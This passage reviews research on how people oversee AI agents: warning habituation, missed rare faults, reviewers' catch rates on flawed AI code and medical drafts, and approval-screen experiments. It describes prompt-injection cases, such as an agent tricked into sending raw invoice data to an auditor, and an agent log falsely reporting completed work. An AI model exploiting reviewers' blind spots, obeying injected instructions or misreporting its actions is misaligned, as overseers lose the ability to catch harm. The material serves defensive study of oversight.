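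Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed behaviour for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. On each of 15 weekdays, students chose three apps from an online store, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions, including charging their credit card and deleting their photos. They made the students pass a quiz on these rules and warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. The store actually belonged to the researchers, and the apps were safe.

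The 102 students in the analysis saw 7,248 warnings, fewer than five per person per day. At the start, they refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%. A second group, for whom the store kept changing the warning's appearance with new colours, symbols or animations, still refused 76%.

Vance and colleagues also fitted a curve to these decisions, estimating from data what Turan's simulation had to assume. Each additional warning cut the odds of refusing a forbidden app by about 2.7% when the warnings' appearance stayed fixed, and by about 1.2% when it changed. A break of a day or more roughly doubled the odds of refusal, although the estimate is imprecise. In the same article's five-day brain-imaging experiment, attention also partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline over the week.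 So rest helps, but a reviewer still begins the next day with some of the earlier loss of attention.

Even at its lowest, the students' catch rate was far higher than that of Anthropic's testers. The students knew exactly which four permissions to look for and had a reason to look, while Anthropic's testers had to notice dangerous commands without any cue. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), cited in Vance and colleagues' review of earlier work, ran an experiment closer to Anthropic's. They showed online workers the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by two-thirds. Both results are close to Anthropic's, where the catch rate averaged 13.6% and fell from 17% to 5%, though noticing a change is not the same as refusing a command.

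People can also bring the habit from other software. Böhme and Köpsell, in *Trained to accept?*, varied a consent dialog in twelve ways for 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it without thinking. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made them less likely to consent. Habits from other software may partly explain the low starting point in Anthropic's experiment, since professional testers have dismissed many dialogs in their careers.

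### Warnings that kept working

Browser warnings have not failed despite years of repetition, which suggests that repetition alone does not make people ignore warnings. Akhawe and Felt measured how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. The data came from ordinary browsing by people who had agreed to share usage statistics.

| Warning | Share clicked through in Firefox | Share clicked through in Chrome |
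|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fake sites were correct, so the share of users who turned back, between 77% and 93%, is close to a true catch rate. Identity warnings often have an innocent cause, such as a badly configured server, so a user who has seen several harmless ones has some reason to ignore the next. Chrome repeated its identity warning on every visit, whereas Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site. Akhawe and Felt can't say how much of the gap between the two browsers this explains, because the warnings also looked different and covered somewhat different sites.

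In Chrome, the most common type of identity error made up 56% of these warnings. Users clicked through it 82% of the time, compared with 57% for expired certificates, a rarer error. They also clicked through the common error faster. Of all users who dismissed a Chrome identity warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

Permission prompts are much more like Chrome's identity warning than like the warnings people heeded, because they appear often and the action they ask about is nearly always harmless. Technical knowledge may not help. Linux users, who tend to be more technically skilled, clicked through Firefox's warning about fake sites 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though this pattern did not hold for every warning.

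### Missing what is rare

If bad proposals are rare, that is another reason, besides repetition, to expect reviewers to miss them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for a target, a task similar to screening X-rays of luggage at an airport. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Epping and colleagues found the same effect, called the prevalence effect, among students sorting blood cells.

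Experts also miss rare targets in their everyday work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists. They spread the cases over nine months, so that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. Rarity was not the only difference between the two settings, but the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

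*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The shift was larger in smaller studies, so the average may be inflated. The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A developer who approves a command and sees nothing go wrong gets similar feedback, which would be misleading if the command had caused a defect with no visible sign.

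Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses more to lapses of attention than to a shifted threshold. The effect is hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person had not yet looked at. In their own experiments, adding extra known targets to the task helped, but mainly with real targets that resembled the added ones.

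That limit matters for reviewers because faults come in many kinds. Even if 1% of proposals are faulty, a particular fault, such as a password left in the code, may appear in only one proposal in several thousand. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

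Anthropic's experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from that of repetition, because each harmless prompt adds to the repetition and also makes danger seem rarer to the tester. The other studies suggest that either is enough to lower the catch rate. In the app store, more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so rarity had little to do with the students' decline. The difference matters when an organisation decides what to change, because sending reviewers a random half of the requests would reduce repetition but leave danger just as rare, while filtering out harmless requests would reduce repetition and make danger less rare.

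### From a prompt to a proposal

Proposals usually arrive less often than permission prompts, and each covers more work. That should slow habituation, though the students in the app store study grew careless even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Proposals also vary more in content, but a reviewer typically sees them in the same layout with the same button, and the agent's explanations may soon sound the same.

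The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, so the experiment mostly measured whether people read the permission prompts at all. Proposals are harder to review in this respect, because a fault can depend on how the rest of the system behaves. A reviewer could therefore do worse on proposals, even after reading every line with full attention.

The pattern's separate apply step might give reviewers a second chance to catch a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* gives some support for this. They had 20 people look for tools among other objects. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 31% of the tools. Others, who could press a key during the next picture to reverse their previous answer, missed 10%. Many of the misses had been slips, in which people saw the tool but answered too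 fast. A second step can't help a reviewer who never saw the fault, and the result applies best to reviewers who approve by reflex, because the average answer in the study took less than three seconds.

Requiring an extra click does not ensure a second review either. Bypassing Firefox's identity warning took three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. Chrome users bypassed warnings about malicious sites more often than Firefox users did, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox only one. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as often as necessary. If so, a merge button pressed straight after an approval adds little protection, and the apply step protects more when the engineer has to look at something new, such as a freshly computed Terraform plan.

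Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which are the kind of changes organisations use the pattern for. It also notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command. But users reject plans for many reasons, including taste, so the rejection rate doesn't show how many of the harmful plans they stopped.

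## Experiments in which people review flawed AI drafts

Several research teams have planted faults in complete AI drafts and counted how many got past reviewers. The faults resemble mistakes a model might make without trying to deceive. These experiments are the closest laboratory match to a person reviewing a proposal before applying it, but none involved a real privileged change.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

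In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to build six small features with a coding agent, such as a waiting list for a class. The agent wrote its code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They handed off each feature once it had passed a set of automatic checks and they were satisfied with it. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a fault that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

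The hand-off is much like merging a pull request whose tests have passed. Mistakes had no real consequences, which probably lowered the catch rate, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. But four of the six tasks contained some kind of fault, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, a catch rate of 39%.

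| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
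| Merge duplicate tags | Splits "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

People with the same tools and similar skills fixed one defect 8% of the time and another 75% of the time. The 39% is an average over the six defects the researchers chose, so a different six could have given a much higher or lower figure.

In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most of the failure seemed to come from people not reading. Here, people did more than run the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but what they did often couldn't have revealed the defect. They reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In the billing task, neither would necessarily show that the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would show it, because the total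 should then be zero.

Participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 cases and produced evidence of the defect in 35 of them. In five of those 35, they had the evidence on screen but didn't recognise what it meant. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. They made the remaining two fixes without a targeted test.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but targeted them better and understood the results more often. Practice and the discovery that the tasks contained traps may each explain part of the gain. Reviewers at work seldom get such quick feedback, because a silent defect may stay hidden for months.

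Seeing the agent fail might also sharpen attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure (50%), but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between (9.1%). Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, and it may be weaker than that. The second group had only six people. The paper also reports that participants caught 40% of all 35 defects that followed a visible failure, or 14 defects, but the two groups add up to 13. One more catch in the second group would double its rate. Participants also caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if their attention had returned to normal, the second group's rate should have been about 39%.

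### Confidence without detection

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed a silent defect. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Asking reviewers how confident they are would therefore do little to help an organisation decide which approvals to recheck.

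Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better. Sixteen participants caught one of their silent defects and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. However, finding a fault may itself make people feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing the same person's reviews, since people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than others. Eye movements and heart rate weren't a reliable guide either.

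*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports a similar gap among 86 programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result is correct. In an online survey, each participant saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether each assertion was correct. Agents often supply tests with the code they propose, and a reviewer who relies on a wrong test may approve wrong code.

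About half of the assertions were wrong. Participants identified 74% of the correct ones and 49% of the wrong ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. For one function, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% recognised that the other was wrong, because it looked plausible and failed only when an input list contained the same number twice.

These results give a catch rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. If a reviewer with those rates checked 1,000 proposals, 10 of them faulty, they would refuse about 5 faulty proposals and about 260 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of the refusals would be justified. A team is unlikely to tolerate that for long, and a reviewer under pressure to refuse less would probably catch fewer faults too, as people do in the experiments on rare targets.

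Kaufman and Murali also predicted that a plain-language comment describing the assertion would help, but even an exact comment didn't significantly improve accuracy. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required made people less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). An agent's explanation of its proposal usually leaves things out too, so it could have the same effect. The evidence that accuracy fell is fairly weak, though, because the study made several comparisons without correcting for their number.

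### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies

Many American hospitals use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which a doctor then edits and sends. This is closely similar to an agent proposing a change that only a human can apply. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, four of them containing errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Each flawed draft got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four.

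Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and another overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Only five doctors flagged that error. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each flawed draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited each draft but left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the substance.

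Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

In practice, clinicians are choosier than the simulation might suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in real pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI system to count errors in drafts from everyday care. It found 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts clinicians used, 60% below the comparison figure of 0.69. Clinicians may have rejected the worse drafts, or they may have used drafts mainly for simple questions, where the AI makes fewer errors.

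The errors in the drafts they used were more often subtle, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care. The experimental evidence doesn't clearly show that omissions like this are especially hard to notice. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in medical notes, argues that they are, because the draft contains no wrong sentence to correct. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that doctors in Biro and colleagues' planted-error work caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

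AI reviewers detect added or altered content better than omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight AI judge designs on pairs of medical notes, one sound and one flawed. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Checking the note against a list of facts from the consultation helped, but even then the better method flagged only 36.9% of notes with omissions. An AI reviewer may therefore catch few of the omissions that a human reviewer misses.

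### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

In another group of experiments, the AI suggests an answer and the doctor writes their own. These experiments are further from the pattern because the doctor never has to approve or refuse a finished draft, but they show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

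Doctors with error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set. The gap was 18.3 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases they concerned, the drop on those cases was about 37 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI, so the average also includes some doctors who probably never saw the errors. Training didn't make doctors immune to the errors, but whether it helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

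Correct recommendations can also raise a doctor's score, so some of the gap may come from missing that help rather than from being misled by wrong advice. Separating the two effects would require a third group of doctors who saw no advice, which the trial didn't include. Such a group would also show how often doctors make the same mistakes unaided.

### Why the catch rates differ

| Study | Reviewers | Faulty share | Catch rate | Means of testing the draft |
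|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | About 33% | Medical knowledge; the patients were fictitious |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | 2 of 6 tasks silently, 2 visibly | 39% for silent defects | Running the code |
| Kaufman and Murali | 86 programmers | About half of assertions | 49% | Working through examples |

The ranking is weak evidence of which reviewers were more skilled. Kaufman and Murali asked people whether each assertion was correct, so somebody who answered at random would have caught half of the wrong ones. In the other two studies, people had a job to finish and had to think of looking for faults themselves, as a reviewer of proposals does. All three catch rates are well above the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers, even though the faults in these studies were subtler. The testers had to notice a single swapped command in a long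 session of routine prompts, whereas people given a complete draft had a reason to read it.

Some faults are easier to see than others. In the coding study, the visible failures blocked the hand-off until somebody dealt with them. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled words stand out, and a clinician who remembers the consultation can compare the note with it. This suggests that reviewers do much better when they have their own knowledge of what the draft should contain. An engineer who has followed an outage has that knowledge, unlike one who knows it only from the agent's summary.

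The evidence on time is harder to interpret. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's survey had nothing to repair, but they still took longer when they recognised a wrong assertion than when they accepted it (123 seconds against 97). But a follow-up study, in which ten programmers reasoned aloud, suggests that people often suspected an error before they checked for it. When the programmers judged an assertion wrong, they usually worked through an example on which it failed, mostly to confirm a doubt they already had.

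Making people spend longer on a draft may not help unless they know what to look for. In the coding study, participants spent the least time on the billing task, an average of 6.1 minutes, and caught the most defects there. They spent 8.7 minutes merging overlapping classes and caught one defect in twelve. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and the wrong advice still lowered their scores.

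Being able to test a draft helps only if the reviewer picks a revealing test and believes the result. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as more sensitive to a treatment than others. The doctors treated patients and saw who recovered, but most didn't discover that the classification was worthless, even in an experiment where the treatment had no effect on anyone. Like the five cases in which programmers produced evidence of a defect but didn't understand what it meant, this suggests that a better testing tool would solve only part of the problem.

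Expertise in the subject seems to help, but not in every study. In the coding study, beginners caught 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Kaufman and Murali found no effect of programming experience, possibly because the functions in their study were short and needed careful logic more than knowledge of large systems.

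Experience had a clearer benefit among radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, all groups rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and to 45.5% even for very experienced ones. An organisation that has its most senior engineers review proposals can expect fewer misses, but it will use the reviewing time that is scarcest.

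## Experiments with harmful proposals and different review screens

The faults in those drafts resembled honest mistakes. An agent may also propose something its user has ruled out, because it misread its instructions or because somebody hijacked it through prompt injection. Several experiments test whether people notice such proposals and whether a better review screen helps. In most of these experiments, the agent would carry out the action itself once the person agreed, so they test permission prompts more than the propose-then-apply pattern. The reviewer has to make the same judgement in both cases, usually with the same information.

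### Harm spread over several steps

Suppose a user has an agent check a batch of supplier invoices and report the result to an outside auditor, who should receive "summary totals only". The agent reads a supplier's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would give the auditor the data the user wanted to withhold.

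The example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026). They call it a cumulative authorization failure, in which an action that looks permitted on its own completes a sequence the user forbade. A reviewer can recognise this kind of failure only by connecting the request with what the agent did earlier. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

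Withholding credentials from the agent doesn't solve this problem, because the agent would copy the rows while drafting, which needs no approval. Even if a person attached report.csv and pressed "send" themselves, the auditor would still receive the rows. Similarly, a saved Terraform plan could show that a file will go to a storage bucket without showing that the file contains customer records.

### Four screens for the same decision

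Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each person approved or refused 12 requests from an agent that worked with email, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests were harmless, and the other six would have broken the user's restrictions.

The first screen had a short description of the action, like a conventional permission prompt. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restriction and a complete chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but connected them. It began with the restriction, quoted word for word. A statement directly above the buttons described the combined effect: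 the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer that file to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind the statement. The screen did not label the action a violation, so reviewers still had to compare it with the restriction themselves.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
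|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging the same facts in a ledger instead of a log may have helped further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests with the ledger than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, which includes no effect. The evidence that the ledger saved time is a little stronger, though the interval for that result only just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

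People with the fuller screens also refused more harmless requests, so general caution may explain some of the fall in harmful approvals. It can't explain all of it, because out of 120 requests of each kind, people with the ledger refused 37 more harmful ones than people with the short description, but only 7 more harmless ones. On the pooled figures, d′, a standard measure of how well people tell the two kinds apart, rises from about 1.3 to 1.8.

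The extra refusals would matter more at work, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. If 10 of 1,000 requests were harmful and people performed as they did in the study, they would stop 7.6 of the harmful requests with the ledger and 4.5 with the short description. With the ledger, they would also refuse about 140 harmless requests instead of about 83, and would need almost five more hours to review all 1,000 at the median times. They would probably catch a smaller share of harmful requests than in the study with any screen, since people miss more when targets are rare.

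People still approved some harmful requests with the ledger. They approved 7 of 40 local violations, even though the screen showed both the restriction and the exact action, compared with 10 of 40 with the log. For cumulative violations, they approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either screen. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may compress such a chain too much, and that reviewers may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The groups are small and overlap, so the breakdown is more useful for suggesting where the ledger fails than for measuring how often.

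### Blocking flagged actions

The ledger's statements in the user study were always correct. In everyday use, a program has to work them out, and a violation it misses does not appear on the reviewer's screen. Hossain and colleagues built such a program and tested it separately, without human reviewers.

The program records the operations the agent actually performs and ignores the agent's account of them. It also keeps a family tree of files. When the agent writes a file z after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file takes on the ancestry of all of them:

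ancestry(z) ⊇ ancestry(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(zₖ).

Renaming or copying the raw invoice rows therefore doesn't hide where they came from. The rule is deliberately cautious, because the agent may not have used everything it read. A permitted file of totals also comes from the raw rows, so the program has to consider both the file's sources and how the agent derived it. Before each consequential action, the program compares the combined effect with the user's restriction and returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

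Two small language models with 8 billion parameters each worked through office tasks. Each model did 120 runs with an attack and 120 without, first with every request approved automatically and then with the program blocking violations and unknowns. Blocking cut the number of attacked runs in which the agent carried out a harmful action from 52 (43.3%) to 6 (5.0%) for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks with blocking, down from 104 to 100 for the first and from 110 to 106 for the second.

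The program prevented 46 of the first model's 52 harmful outcomes, or 88%, while people with the best screen stopped 76% of harmful requests. The program also interfered less with legitimate work. The cases differed, so these comparisons are loose.

In separate tests, the complete program flagged 86% of cumulative violations. When the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, it flagged 20%, which suggests roughly how few violations checking single actions would catch. Without the user's restriction, it flagged 37.5%, and its false alarms rose from 4.2% to 12.5%, so general warnings about sensitive actions are a poor substitute for the user's own rule. The program flagged 75% of violations in attacks adapted to it. When part of the record was missing, it flagged 64%, and the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks because the program blocked every unknown.

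An organisation using the propose-then-apply pattern could run such a check on each proposal before a person reads it, but it would have to record what the agent reads and drafts as well as its privileged changes. Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of which evidence is missing.

### When people aren't looking for trouble

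The volunteers in the four-screen study knew that their job was to judge requests, whereas Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured what people notice while busy with another task. Each of their 303 participants used an agent to help with three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or preparing a medical report. In every task, an attacker had supposedly turned the agent against its user. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

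With only a general notice at the start of the session, 8.6% perceived a problem, counting "unsure" answers, and 2.7% also described it correctly. Li and colleagues present the first figure as a share of participants, but their totals fit a share of tasks, about 47 of 549. Across all versions of the study, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived a problem in at least one task.

People reported their impressions after finishing the work and did not approve or refuse a proposal, so neither figure is a catch rate in the usual sense. Every task contained a deception, so the study also can't show how often people would have found a sound result suspicious. Still, the gap between 8.6% and the 45% of harmful requests that people refused with the plainest of the four screens suggests that being asked for a decision, and expecting some requests to be bad, makes a large difference.

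Stronger warnings helped more people perceive a problem. A reminder beside every answer raised the share who did to 20.0%, and a dialog that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25.0%. The dialog worked best where checking was easy. In a web-search task, the share rose from 9.8% to 50%, but in a comparison of travel options, only from 7.9% to 15%. Some people who missed the deception took the warnings as a sign of a well-protected system and trusted the agent more. The sizes of the warning groups are unclear because Li and colleagues give them as 101, 103 and 99 when describing the design, but as 183, 60 and 60 in the results.

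People with technical expertise perceived a problem in 6.8% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and argue that experts judge the quality of the output but trust the process behind it. They report no significance test, and chance could easily produce a gap of this size (about 14 of 207 tasks against 33 of 342). The safer reading is that technical expertise did not visibly help people notice these problems, although it did help programmers and radiologists find ordinary errors in their own fields.

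Asking people to decide on each action doesn't guarantee that they pay close attention to what the user wanted either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 people who had to decide on every action allowed 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task (40.3%). Nobody had expressly forbidden these actions, and some must have seemed helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they allowed 32% of the requests.

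Another group in the same experiment first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The "ask" rules left the decision until a request arrived, and participants then approved 133 of 199 overreaching requests (66.8%). The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they applied to. The comparison with the first group is imperfect because people's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended.

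*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), an earlier survey, is closer to the pattern because its participants chose between drafts that a person would send. In it, 300 people wrote a message or post and then compared it with an agent's version that contained sensitive details, such as confidential work information in a reply to the user's mother. Of the participants, 48% preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. The rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% with people's own drafts. It would rise to 38.4% if only those who preferred the agent's version used it, and to 55.0% if those who thought both were good also used it.

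The participants themselves judged how harmful each disclosure was, rating it after they had chosen. The researchers hadn't mentioned privacy until then, and most people had explained their choice by other qualities, such as tone or catchy wording. Many thus passed over a disclosure in a fluent draft but objected to it when they saw it listed separately.

### Clearer traces and false confidence

Agents often supply a trace, a step-by-step account of what they did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft on whether a clearer trace helps people find errors. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who worked with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the second and third studies, participants judged finished answers to questions, so nothing awaited their approval.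 Their task was still much like that of a reviewer who reads an agent's account of its work before merging a change.

In the first study, people used the existing trace, a long list of steps with screenshots, and found it tiring to read. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items as added to an online order. The participant believed the log, although the browser showed only two.

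The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a cited text and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

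In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new screen with the old one. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old screen and 77.1% with the new one. The average time participants took to correctly reject a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230. But their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more correct answers with the new screen.

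The green check marks on the new screen may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's trace, so a requirement got a check mark even if the trace falsely claimed that the agent had met it. In the four-screen study, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. The results may differ because the ledger's statements were correct and did not rely on the agent's account, but the studies also differed in many other ways. Hossain and colleagues next want to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

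Watching an agent work can also divide a person's attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people fell for manipulative web pages less often in 14 of 16 tasks when supervising an agent than when working alone. Yet they reported noticing fewer of the manipulations, apparently because they had to follow both the agent's written plan and its live actions at once. A good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor noticed the danger.

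### What a reviewer needs to see

The user's original restriction should appear in full beside the proposal. Reviewers forget wording, and under the propose-then-apply pattern the reviewer may be a colleague who never heard the words "summary totals only". The four-screen study can't show how much the restriction helped by itself, because the third screen added it together with the log. But without the restriction, the automated program had more misses and three times as many false alarms, which suggests that it matters a good deal.

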